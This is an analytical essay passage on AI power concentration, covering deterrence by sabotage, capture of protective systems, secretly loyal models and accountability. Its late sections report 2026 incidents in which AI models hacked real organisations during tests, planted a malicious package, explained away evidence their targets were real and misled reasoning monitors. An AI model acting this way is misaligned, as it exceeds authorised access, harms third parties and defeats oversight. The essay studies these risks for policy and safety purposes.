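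Training time also limits how far the leader can pull ahead. If each new generation takes three months to train, a company with a three-month lead can finish only one more generation before its rivals reach the point where it started. The company would need to train models much faster to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. However, AI might shorten training, or improve the software around a model without retraining it.

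A coalition is useful only if it forms in time. Suppose the leader has 35% of the total power and four rivals share the rest equally. Any three rivals together are stronger than the leader. But if the leader's power doubles every month and theirs doubles every two months, the leader will be stronger than all four combined in less than two months. The rivals would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and act before then, even though the leader might be hiding its best model. Millidge's argument is convincing for an AI industry that improves at something like its past pace, but much less so for one in which AI does most of the research. The loss data from 2026 make the second possibility harder to dismiss than when Millidge spoke.

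### Whether defenders could hold out

The lag matters less if defending is easy. The offence-defence balance, meaning how hard attacking is compared with defending, differs from field to field and can change as both sides spend more.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe how this could work in software, drawing on research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 1% chance that they find the same one, so the attacker will almost always have a flaw it can use. If the defender has fixed 90 and the attacker finds five, the attacker has about a 42% chance of finding at least one that is still unfixed. That chance falls to 5% if the defender has fixed 99, and to zero if the defender has fixed all 100. On average, each of the last ten repairs lowers the attacker's chance by about four percentage points,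 compared with less than one for each of the first 90.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders of power grids and water systems will get that far. Some of these systems must run without interruption, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, so flaws can go unpatched for years or decades. Frequently updated programs such as Chrome are in a much better position. In 2026, companies patched their own code far faster than volunteers patched open-source projects, which supports this distinction. In biology, Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep a strong advantage because a pathogen copies itself while people are still developing a cure.

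The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2022 that aligned AIs may be unable to protect the world from a rogue one, even if they are just as capable. A rogue AI can threaten everybody with a pandemic or a nuclear war, while the defenders have to keep people alive. The people in charge of an aligned AI may also be slow to trust it with drastic measures, and they have to obey the law, which a rogue AI can ignore.

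Byrnes's argument is a strong one against assuming that two equally capable AIs are equally powerful. However, a rogue AI has weaknesses. It needs electricity, computers and repairs, so killing everyone would be self-defeating until it had enough robots to replace human workers. It may also start with few resources, while the defenders have factories, armies and the help of most people. These advantages help most before an attack. A country could build air filters and stockpile protective equipment over several years, but not in the days after somebody releases a pathogen. The argument therefore shows that it is dangerous to rely on good AIs to respond after a rogue AI has appeared, more than it shows that defence is hopeless.

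Some writers went further in 2025, arguing that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in just one domain that is enough for a takeover, however good the defence is elsewhere. This is almost true by definition, because the claim covers only domains where winning is enough. It is still a useful warning against averaging the strength of defences across domains. A country with excellent software security but no protection against pathogens is still vulnerable to an AI that can make them.

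The risk depends on how many such domains exist and how many steps each takeover would require. If there are five domains and the defenders have an independent 90% chance of holding each one, they hold all five only 59% of the time. But if an attacker has to complete four steps in one domain without being noticed, with a 50% chance of detection at each step, it succeeds only about 6% of the time. If it could try all five domains this way, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 28%. If the defenders shut it down after the first detection, its chance would stay at about 6%, because it would have only one real attempt.

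One mistake can therefore defeat a rogue AI too, if the defenders can find and switch off all its copies. The claim from 2025 is most worrying for weapons that take few visible steps to make, such as a pathogen that someone could build in an ordinary laboratory.

### Why a change of arrangement could provoke an attack

A country that fears a rival's central protective system has the best chance of disabling it by attacking before it is ready. For example, the country might think an attack has a 30% chance of success now but only a 5% chance once the system is running. The rival can promise never to abuse its power, but nothing would force it to keep that promise later.

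Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the United States did not use its four years as the only nuclear power to disarm everybody else. These cases count against the model's assumption that the leader attacks as soon as it can.

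Moving towards several equal systems can also tempt the leading country to overpower the others. Suppose that country agrees to share its technology so that its rivals can build their own protective systems. Its lead would shrink every month that it shared. If it stopped trusting its rivals halfway through, it might conclude that this was its last chance to win. The rivals would meanwhile be installing machines that could be used against it, and it might not be able to tell whether they were meant for defence or attack.

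Both cases are what political scientists call commitment problems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight even when a bargain would leave both better off, either because they can't trust each other to keep it or because each has private information that it would gain by misrepresenting. If the follower gives up resources to keep the peace, the leader becomes stronger and has even more reason to attack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to a conflict between AIs and people, where AI abilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret.

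In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack, because it might be the weaker one. But this uncertainty also makes a bargain harder, since neither side knows how much to concede. Publishing measurements such as OpenAI's loss data could therefore help countries that can make enforceable agreements, but increase the danger for those that can't. A gradual change would be safer if inspectors could confirm each step and no single step gave one side a decisive advantage.

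### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of a first strike could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because their survival is in danger whether the state controls the resulting AI or loses control of it. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying.

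Rivals would begin with spying and move to more serious measures only if they had to:

- **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with a model's training so that it turns out worse than expected.
- **Open cyberattacks.** The attackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
- **Wider hostilities.** The attackers threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

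The threat is credible, they argue, because large data centres are easy to find and nobody can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, sabotage reduces the lag. A rival 60 days behind catches up if it sets the leader back by 60 days.

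Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, and to build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a centre that only runs consumer services, and AI inspectors might confirm that a project obeys the rules without revealing its secrets. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable. The standoff is meant to give states time to improve verification, not to last for decades.

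MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than it first appears. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, which is usually hard to miss, but a state that practises MAIM has to act on a forecast, before the dangerous AI exists. If it reviewed a rival's project every month and had a 2% chance each time of wrongly deciding that the project had gone too far, it would have about a 22% chance of launching an unjustified attack within a year. Inspections could reduce that figure, but only if the rival let the inspectors see enough.

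Rivals may also struggle to tell what to attack. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, with hardly any change in pretraining loss, so a rival that watched only for huge pretraining runs could miss an important advance. A model that a company keeps for internal use leaves even fewer signs. Destroying one data centre achieves little once the leader has copied a finished model to several places, so a threat to attack has to work early, when the evidence is weakest.

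*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes an alternative to great powers threatening to attack one another to control AI. The alternative would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of preventive war, and so avoids the danger that sabotage escalates into a wider war. However, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will restrain themselves voluntarily, because militaries want some of the abilities that a pause would forbid, and because a treaty that nobody can verify would leave each side fearing the other's secret work.

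Both approaches need better verification than exists today. Without it, a state that relies on restraint may be cheated, and one that relies on sabotage may attack a harmless project. Such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, which is a good reason to rule out physical attacks while inspections or quieter measures might still work.

Sabotage would also do little against small groups or a rogue AI with no data centre of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists are less predictable than states, and propose trying to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from them. Countries would therefore still need protective systems even if the standoff held, and those systems would have to run on data centres that every rival had prepared to attack.

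## Who could seize control of a protective system

A rival that captures a protective system can use it, whereas bombing a data centre only puts the system there out of action. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that cyberattacks on automated armies would be especially attractive because a successful attacker would gain control of the other side's forces as well as disabling them. The attacker could also be domestic, such as someone at the company that built the system or a leader who wants to stay in office.

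### Taking over the operator by law

Some ways of taking control are legal. The US government can seize private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the government might have to pay far less to take control of Anthropic than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was aiming for when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Under the structure Anthropic described to investors, a trust would control one special share that lets it choose most of the board, and a body called Founder LLC would own another that carries 50.1% of the votes. Seizing only these two shares would give the government control of Anthropic, and neither share has any claim on the company's economic value.

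Other AI companies also separate control from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but has 61% of the votes, and the non-profit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock and can appoint the whole board. These structures keep ordinary investors from taking over, but they mean a government trying to seize control would have fewer people to replace.

Porcaro expects obstacles. Shareholders would sue, a court might reject such an unusual method, and a president might need approval from Congress to act. The company's engineers might also leave, which is a serious threat today but will weaken as AI does more of their work.

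A government can also seek control by buying shares in the companies that operate a protective system. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). By November, the US government owned stakes in 40 companies, which *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls bids for control. A small stake would not give a government control of a protective system, but if it held shares in several competing operators, they would be less independent of one another than they appeared.

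Cotra worries that a company could overpower governments, but one reader of the essay thought a government was much more likely to nationalise the companies. Nationalisation would not always be capture, since officials might step in to stop a reckless company from releasing something dangerous. It would become capture if they then used the AI system to hold on to power.

### When nobody else has to agree

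Someone with lawful authority over a protective system might want to use it unlawfully. Until now, such a person has needed many people's help. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders of elite units refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such help. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. A leader who replaced both with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need anyone's support.

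Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If one AI model controls 1,000 drones instead, and has a 1% chance of refusing, the plot has a 99% chance of going ahead. Real soldiers influence one another, so 1 in 23,000 is too low, but the difference would still be large.

An AI could also be a better safeguard than soldiers. If its developers had trained it to refuse such orders reliably, a single refusal would ground all 1,000 drones. Foresight Institute doubts that operators will wait for such training. It says the Nuremberg trials helped establish that people have a duty to disobey plainly illegitimate orders, and that automatic enforcement lacks this check unless somebody builds it in. Building it in takes longer, so it is easiest to deploy the machines without it.

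Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a few senior people in a company or government could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to prepare a coup by designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might be enough.

The plotters would have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized, after removing the people who could have restrained it. If the AI was misaligned, it might keep that power, and the attempted coup might end in an AI takeover that nobody wanted.

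### Loyalties hidden in the model

A plotter inside an AI company may not need authority over the protective system once it is running if the system was loyal to them from the start. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or group's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Researchers can already train such loyalties into models that anyone can download, and tests that look only at a model's answers can miss them. The paper also mentions a leading model in public use that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can favour one person, though it doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour deliberately.

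Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four kinds of defence. Developers can secure the computers on which they build a model, check its training data, examine the finished model's behaviour and internal workings, and monitor what it does in use. Monitoring is valuable because it does not require certainty that the model is free of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will fix this.

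A hidden loyalty could also outlast the person who planted it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a secretly loyal AI that helps to build its successor could pass the loyalty on. If five agencies ran copies of that successor, all five copies would inherit it. Rival developers with the skill to examine each other's models would have a better chance of exposing the problem and a commercial reason to do so.

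### What a thief would get

An outsider who steals a protective system's model gets only a copy. The thief would learn what the system fails to notice and could test attacks on the copy in private, but would not gain the system's sensors, drones or authority over laboratories. Theft alone is therefore more useful for getting past the system than for ruling through it. To rule through it, the thief would need to break into the running system and give it orders.

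The information that a system has collected is also worth stealing. Foresight Institute gives the example of Google, whose employees tried several times, without success, to make Gmail store messages encrypted. A foreign state later hacked Google, and the US government demanded customers' information through secret national-security letters. Others could exploit the data even if Google did not abuse it. A central protective system would hold far more sensitive records, and hackers and governments would know where to find them.

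### Pressure from industry and customers

Capture can also happen gradually, without any single event that would alarm the public. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which governments, desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries, give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and transport, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho does not forecast that this will happen.

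A government that depended on one company for protection would struggle to discipline the company, since the government couldn't risk losing the service. With five suppliers, it could drop one. However, competing companies often want the same things from regulators, such as lighter inspections and limited liability, and five lobbying together may have as much influence as one.

Governments that fund a protective system can also corrupt it. Bengio worried that a government paying for his proposed defensive laboratories would want help against foreign competitors or its political opponents at home. He therefore wanted several democracies to negotiate the funding together and rule out such uses. This arrangement would work best if no single government provided most of the money. If five governments each paid a fifth of a laboratory's budget, the laboratory could refuse one government's demands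 and lose at most a fifth of its funding.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a real case of a customer putting pressure on an AI supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. When Anthropic would not drop its restrictions, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to cut ties, and told military contractors that they could not do unrelated business with it. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that this was illegal punishment, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports, though a narrower case was still before an appeals court. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government may refuse to buy on a supplier's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier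 for insisting on them.

An operator's refusal to help a government would not necessarily be more effective if there were several operators, because the government could go to a competitor with fewer scruples. A sole operator's refusal would be harder to get around, but the government would then have a stronger reason to seize the operator.

### Does more power attract worse people?

Foresight Institute expects central power to attract people who want to seize it. It adds that the greater the power, the fiercer the competition for it and the less likely it is that all the competitors have good intentions. Choosing good leaders does not solve the problem, because they become targets for people who want to replace or blackmail them.

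The usual reply is that a society can guard one system better than many. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation, examines this argument for AI companies. Merging several projects would leave fewer security systems that could fail. The merged project would have more money to spend on protection and could probably use the government's best security. But it might also provoke more serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging also wouldn't remove weaknesses that depend on size, since a project with twice as many employees has twice as many people for a spy to recruit.

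Whether better guarding is enough depends on how many more attacks the central system attracts. Suppose each serious attempt to capture it has a 1% chance of success, compared with 2% for a smaller system. If each system faces five attempts, the central one has about a 5% chance of being captured and the smaller one about 10%. But if the central system's greater power attracts 20 attempts, its risk rises to about 18%, which is higher than the smaller system's even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

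### One guarded system or five weaker ones

Suppose, more favourably to the central system, that it has a 5% chance of capture over some period, while each of five weaker systems has a 10% chance. If the five captures are independent and a plotter needs at least three of the systems to take control, the risk is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

But if any one captured system can do catastrophic harm, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The last row of the table assumes that half of each system's 10% risk comes from a shared supplier, so capturing that supplier would mean capturing all five systems at once.

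| Arrangement | A plotter needs three of the five | Any one can cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One well-guarded system | 5% | 5% |
| Five weaker systems, independent | 0.9% | 41% |
| Five weaker systems, shared supplier | 5.1% | 28% |

For the central system, both columns simply give its own chance of capture.

Which column applies depends partly on the plotter's aim. Someone who wants to rule the country has to overcome the systems that resist, so five systems of similar strength offer good protection. Someone who wants to release a pathogen may need only one system that will unlock a laboratory or approve a dangerous DNA order. Speed also matters. If a captured system's drones could kill thousands of people in ten minutes, having four others that could defeat it in an hour would not help much.

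In the second column, the five systems would match the central system only if each had a risk of about 1%, so each would have to be better guarded than the central system. In the first column, they would match it even if each had a risk of almost 19%.

Operators can move some dangers from the second column to the first by limiting what any system can do alone. For example, opening a store of dangerous viruses or launching armed drones could require approval from three operators. A central system could have a similar lock. If five separate bodies held its keys and three had to agree, a plotter who could succeed only through the keyholders would have the same 0.9% chance of success, and no other systems could cause a catastrophe on their own. But a model with a hidden loyalty might bypass all five keyholders.

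Sharing a supplier removes the five systems' entire advantage over the single one in the first column. It lowers the second figure from 41% to 28% because captures tend to happen together instead of one at a time, but when they do, the plotter gets all five systems. The supplier might be the company that trains the model or the one that runs the data centres. Five operators in one country also share a government, which could use the law to take over all of them. Moving some operators abroad would reduce that risk, but it would give foreign governments the same power over part of the country's protection.

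### The case for a single Western project

Forethought's note is about who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Whoever controlled the only AGI project in the West would probably also control the best available protection, although the project is not itself a protective system.

A single project would have no Western rival to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. Pooling the West's computing power might increase its lead over China, which would give the project time to pause at the most dangerous stage. Having fewer projects would also reduce the chance that somebody builds a misaligned AI by mistake.

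Forethought doubts that the gains would be so large. China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up and trying harder to steal the Western model. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Competition can also encourage safety when companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers with safer products. And governments could regulate the race without merging the companies.

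Forethought considers concentration of power the largest drawback of a single project. Nobody outside the project would have both similar expertise and a commercial reason to expose wrongdoing, so it would be easier to plant hidden loyalties in its AI systems. The project would have little reason to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the US government, because a president can oversee one project more closely than five. Its founders could add internal checks and require it to sell access, but a powerful project could later abandon these policies, whereas separate companies have to sell good products to survive.

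Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad". It says this view might change if only a merged project could keep its models safe from theft, or if regulation could not restrain competing companies. The conclusion also depends on the estimated chance that a misaligned AI will destroy civilisation, which Forethought puts below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for more time to make AI safe.

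It seems to Forethought that the quality of the design matters much more than the number of projects. Some designs combine central control with competition. A central project could train and test models but be required to share versions almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores having several governments build AGI together. That would make it harder for one government to take over, as long as the project's computers and staff were not all within reach of the same army.

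### Selling the best model and obeying the law

Cotra's two remedies would leave the companies separate but limit what the leading one could do with its AI. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them to do otherwise.

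The sales rule is meant to prevent exclusive access. It would help rivals, governments and the public defend themselves, but it would not make them equal to the company. If the company can run a million copies of a model and its largest customer can afford only 50,000, the company still has 20 times as much AI labour. The company could also set a price few can pay, which is why Forethought's similar proposal specifies cheap access.

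The rule is hardest to defend for models that are too dangerous to sell widely. Forethought suggests a narrower rule that might work better here. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would limit its lead without putting its most dangerous model on the market, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

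Selling a model does not remove a hidden loyalty and could make it far more dangerous. If the leading company's model secretly served the company's chief executive, the sales rule would encourage everyone else to install it in their own defences. The rule would therefore be safe only if the second remedy also worked.

Training models to obey the law could restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers. If a chief executive ordered a law-abiding system to attack parliament, it would refuse. Clear cases like this matter most in a coup, and the system would not need exceptional legal skill to recognise them.

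The remedy is weaker when the plotter controls the law. A government that had lawfully taken over the operator could pass an emergency act, or appoint officials who would approve its orders. In a self-coup, the president and the legislature might each claim the law was on their side. The system could refuse to help either until they settled the dispute, but if it stopped work entirely, the country would be exposed during a constitutional crisis. A better rule might be for the system to keep blocking cyberattacks and screening for pathogens but refuse any new use of force against people in its own country. Developers would have to choose this rule in advance, and training might not instil it reliably.

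A plotter could also gain by capturing the third party that checked compliance with both remedies, because everyone would trust a tampered model that it had certified. If five inspectors all had to approve each model, the plotter would need to corrupt or deceive all five, but any one of them could delay an urgent repair.

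## Who answers when a protective system does harm

A protective system can hurt people even if nobody has captured it. It may mistake an innocent event for a threat and respond exactly as its designers intended, too fast for anyone to object. Somebody then has to find out what went wrong, compensate the victims and make a repeat less likely. It is easy to know whom to blame when there is one central operator, but mistakes are easier to discover when there are several.

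### One wrongful shutdown

Suppose a hospital's new backup program starts copying 40,000 patient files to a data centre abroad at two in the morning. A protective system wrongly classifies this as a rogue AI stealing data and cuts the hospital's connection within seconds. Ambulances go to other hospitals for six hours, and a patient dies on the longer journey.

If one national agency runs the system, the family knows whom to sue. But the agency holds the records, employs the engineers who understand them and probably wrote the standard for a reasonable response. It may say that any competent system would have done the same, and the family can't test that claim because no other system was watching that traffic. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over officials' discretionary judgments, and the agency would argue that choosing the alarm's sensitivity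 was such a judgment.

Now suppose several operators share the work. The hospital's operator cut the connection because a foreign operator sent it a warning, which relied on a third company's list of threats. A fourth operator saw the same traffic and raised no alarm. This is good evidence that the mistake was avoidable, and the fourth operator has a commercial reason to publicise it. But the other three each have a defence, and all three defences may be true. The hospital's operator says it followed the agreed rules, the foreign operator says it marked the warning as uncertain, and the third company says it never meant its list to trigger automatic action.

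Courts can solve part of this by letting the family collect the full amount from any responsible party and leaving the defendants to argue over their shares. That works only if the court can reach at least one of them, and operators can choose where to base themselves. Suppose an operator could spend $5 million on testing to prevent an accident that would otherwise do $10 million of damage. If local courts would make it pay 90% of the time, skipping the tests costs it $9 million on average, so it will test. If it moves to a country where it would pay only 30% of the time, skipping them costs $3 million on average, so it will skip them. The hospital's country could prevent this by requiring every operator that protects its hospitals to accept its courts' jurisdiction and keep a deposit in the country.

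A court also learns much less from comparing operators if they all run the same model, because each could cite the others as proof that its response was normal.

### What the law lets a defensive AI do

AI systems are not legal persons, so their owners answer for what the systems do. A defensive AI therefore has roughly the powers of whatever body it works for.

| Legal form | What it may do to somebody else's system | Whom it answers to |
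|---|---|---|
| Security company | Only what the system's owner agrees to | Customers and courts |
| Police force | Search or disable it with legal authority, usually a warrant, inside its own territory | Courts and elected officials |
| Army | Attack it in war or self-defence, within the laws of war | Political leaders |
| Security service | Spy on it or disrupt it secretly if its own country's law allows, though the target's country will probably call this a crime | Ministers and a few cleared overseers |
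| Sovereign | Whatever its own laws permit | Nobody above it |

Legal responsibility depends most on whether the machine's owner consented. American computer-crime law forbids breaking into other people's machines, even to stop an attack, but it exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. In 2021, for example, the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' software from hundreds of email servers in the United States without asking the owners first.

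In the hospital example, cutting the connection was probably lawful because the hospital had agreed to the service. If the system had then broken into the foreign data centre to delete the copied files, the legal problem would have depended on who ran the system. A security company would have committed a crime, a police force would have acted outside its jurisdiction, and an army might have used force against another country.

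When armies use autonomous weapons, it can also be unclear who ordered an attack. Foresight Institute cites a 2020 drone strike in Libya as one carried out with no human in the loop. If no person chose the target, a court has to consider who deployed the machine and set its rules.

These limits could leave a defensive AI unable to act against a patient opponent. If an AI gathered money, computers and allies legally, the police would have no grounds to stop it until it broke a law, and by then it might be too late. A government could give defensive AIs wider powers, but it would also be excusing more of their mistakes.

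A central protector would probably combine several of these forms. An agency that was a police force, an army and a security service at once could act in whichever role had the loosest rules for a given action. A sovereign AI would not answer to political leaders at all. It might have to seek its own mandate from voters, and it is unclear whether they would accept that.

### The break-ins of 2026

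In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their AI models had attacked real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. These cases are the best evidence so far of how people discover and explain harm by an automated system, although the models were not protecting anybody.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic contacted the victims and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed the break-in.

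Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

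Other cases soon followed. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access this time. The next day, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, which it blamed on an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had also hacked other companies.

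Having several developers helped. Anthropic checked its own files because a rival had confessed, and it urged other laboratories to check theirs. A sole developer would have had no such prompt. But Anthropic found three break-ins itself, and the British institute caught Mythos 5 because it was running the test, so neither discovery was made by a rival. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name its victims. Outsiders therefore could not easily check the story with them.

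Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

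In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The correction counts in Anthropic's favour because it put more of the blame on the company's own training, after an earlier account had spread the blame to a contractor. However, Congress had already heard the earlier account, which was more comfortable for Anthropic.

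Anthropic's method for separating the causes could be very useful in other cases. The company reran the models from points partway through each incident, after changing the evidence they saw. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, so clearer instructions might have prevented that break-in. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

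Investigators could replay the night the system cut the hospital's connection in the same way, leaving out the foreign operator's warning. If the system still cut the connection every time, the warning was probably not the cause. No court can rerun a human official's decision like this. However, the replay requires a complete record and a copy of the model, and the system's operator controls both.

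### What METR could see and publish

Outside investigators have already run into this difficulty. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry covered about 1,300 very long transcripts, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. The investigators used AI agents to help with the analysis, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident.

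METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

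For this October review, METR saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but none of the systems it described. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or block it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Then, from 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). But as METR's evidence improved, the public saw less of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers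 speed up.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the cut material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this important disagreement on trust.

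In this case, Anthropic kept its methods secret so that competitors wouldn't learn them. A central operator would have fewer competitors, but it could cite national security as a reason for secrecy.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

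Gyges is right that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, though it can publish a damaging conclusion, as it did in October. Gyges's "no" still seems too strong, because knowing that an outsider will look can improve a company's own search. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing files for METR.

A single evaluator can also compare rival companies in a way that none of them could. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But if METR overlooks a problem at one company, it may overlook the same problem at all four.

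### Logs, audits and deadlines

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators do not have to rely on the airline's account. A protective system could keep a log of everything it observed, classified, decided and did. Publishing the log immediately would show attackers what the system looks for and might expose private information, so the operator could release it after a delay of, say, 90 days. In the meantime, the system would publish a short digital fingerprint of each hour's log. If anyone later altered the log, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

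A fingerprint can't show that an entry was true. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed that attack because the reasoning misled them too. In the Hugging Face attack, at least 96 transcripts contained successfully faked tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts. A recorder should therefore take its data directly from the network and the machines, independently of the model's account.

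Somebody also has to read the log. Anthropic had a record of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone noticed it, and reporting deadlines don't address that delay. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, so a deadline that ran from discovery would have saved little time. California's definition of a critical safety incident also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover a break-in that physically hurts nobody.

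These laws apply to companies that develop AI. They probably would not cover a federal agency that ran a central protective system, although the agency could do far more harm.

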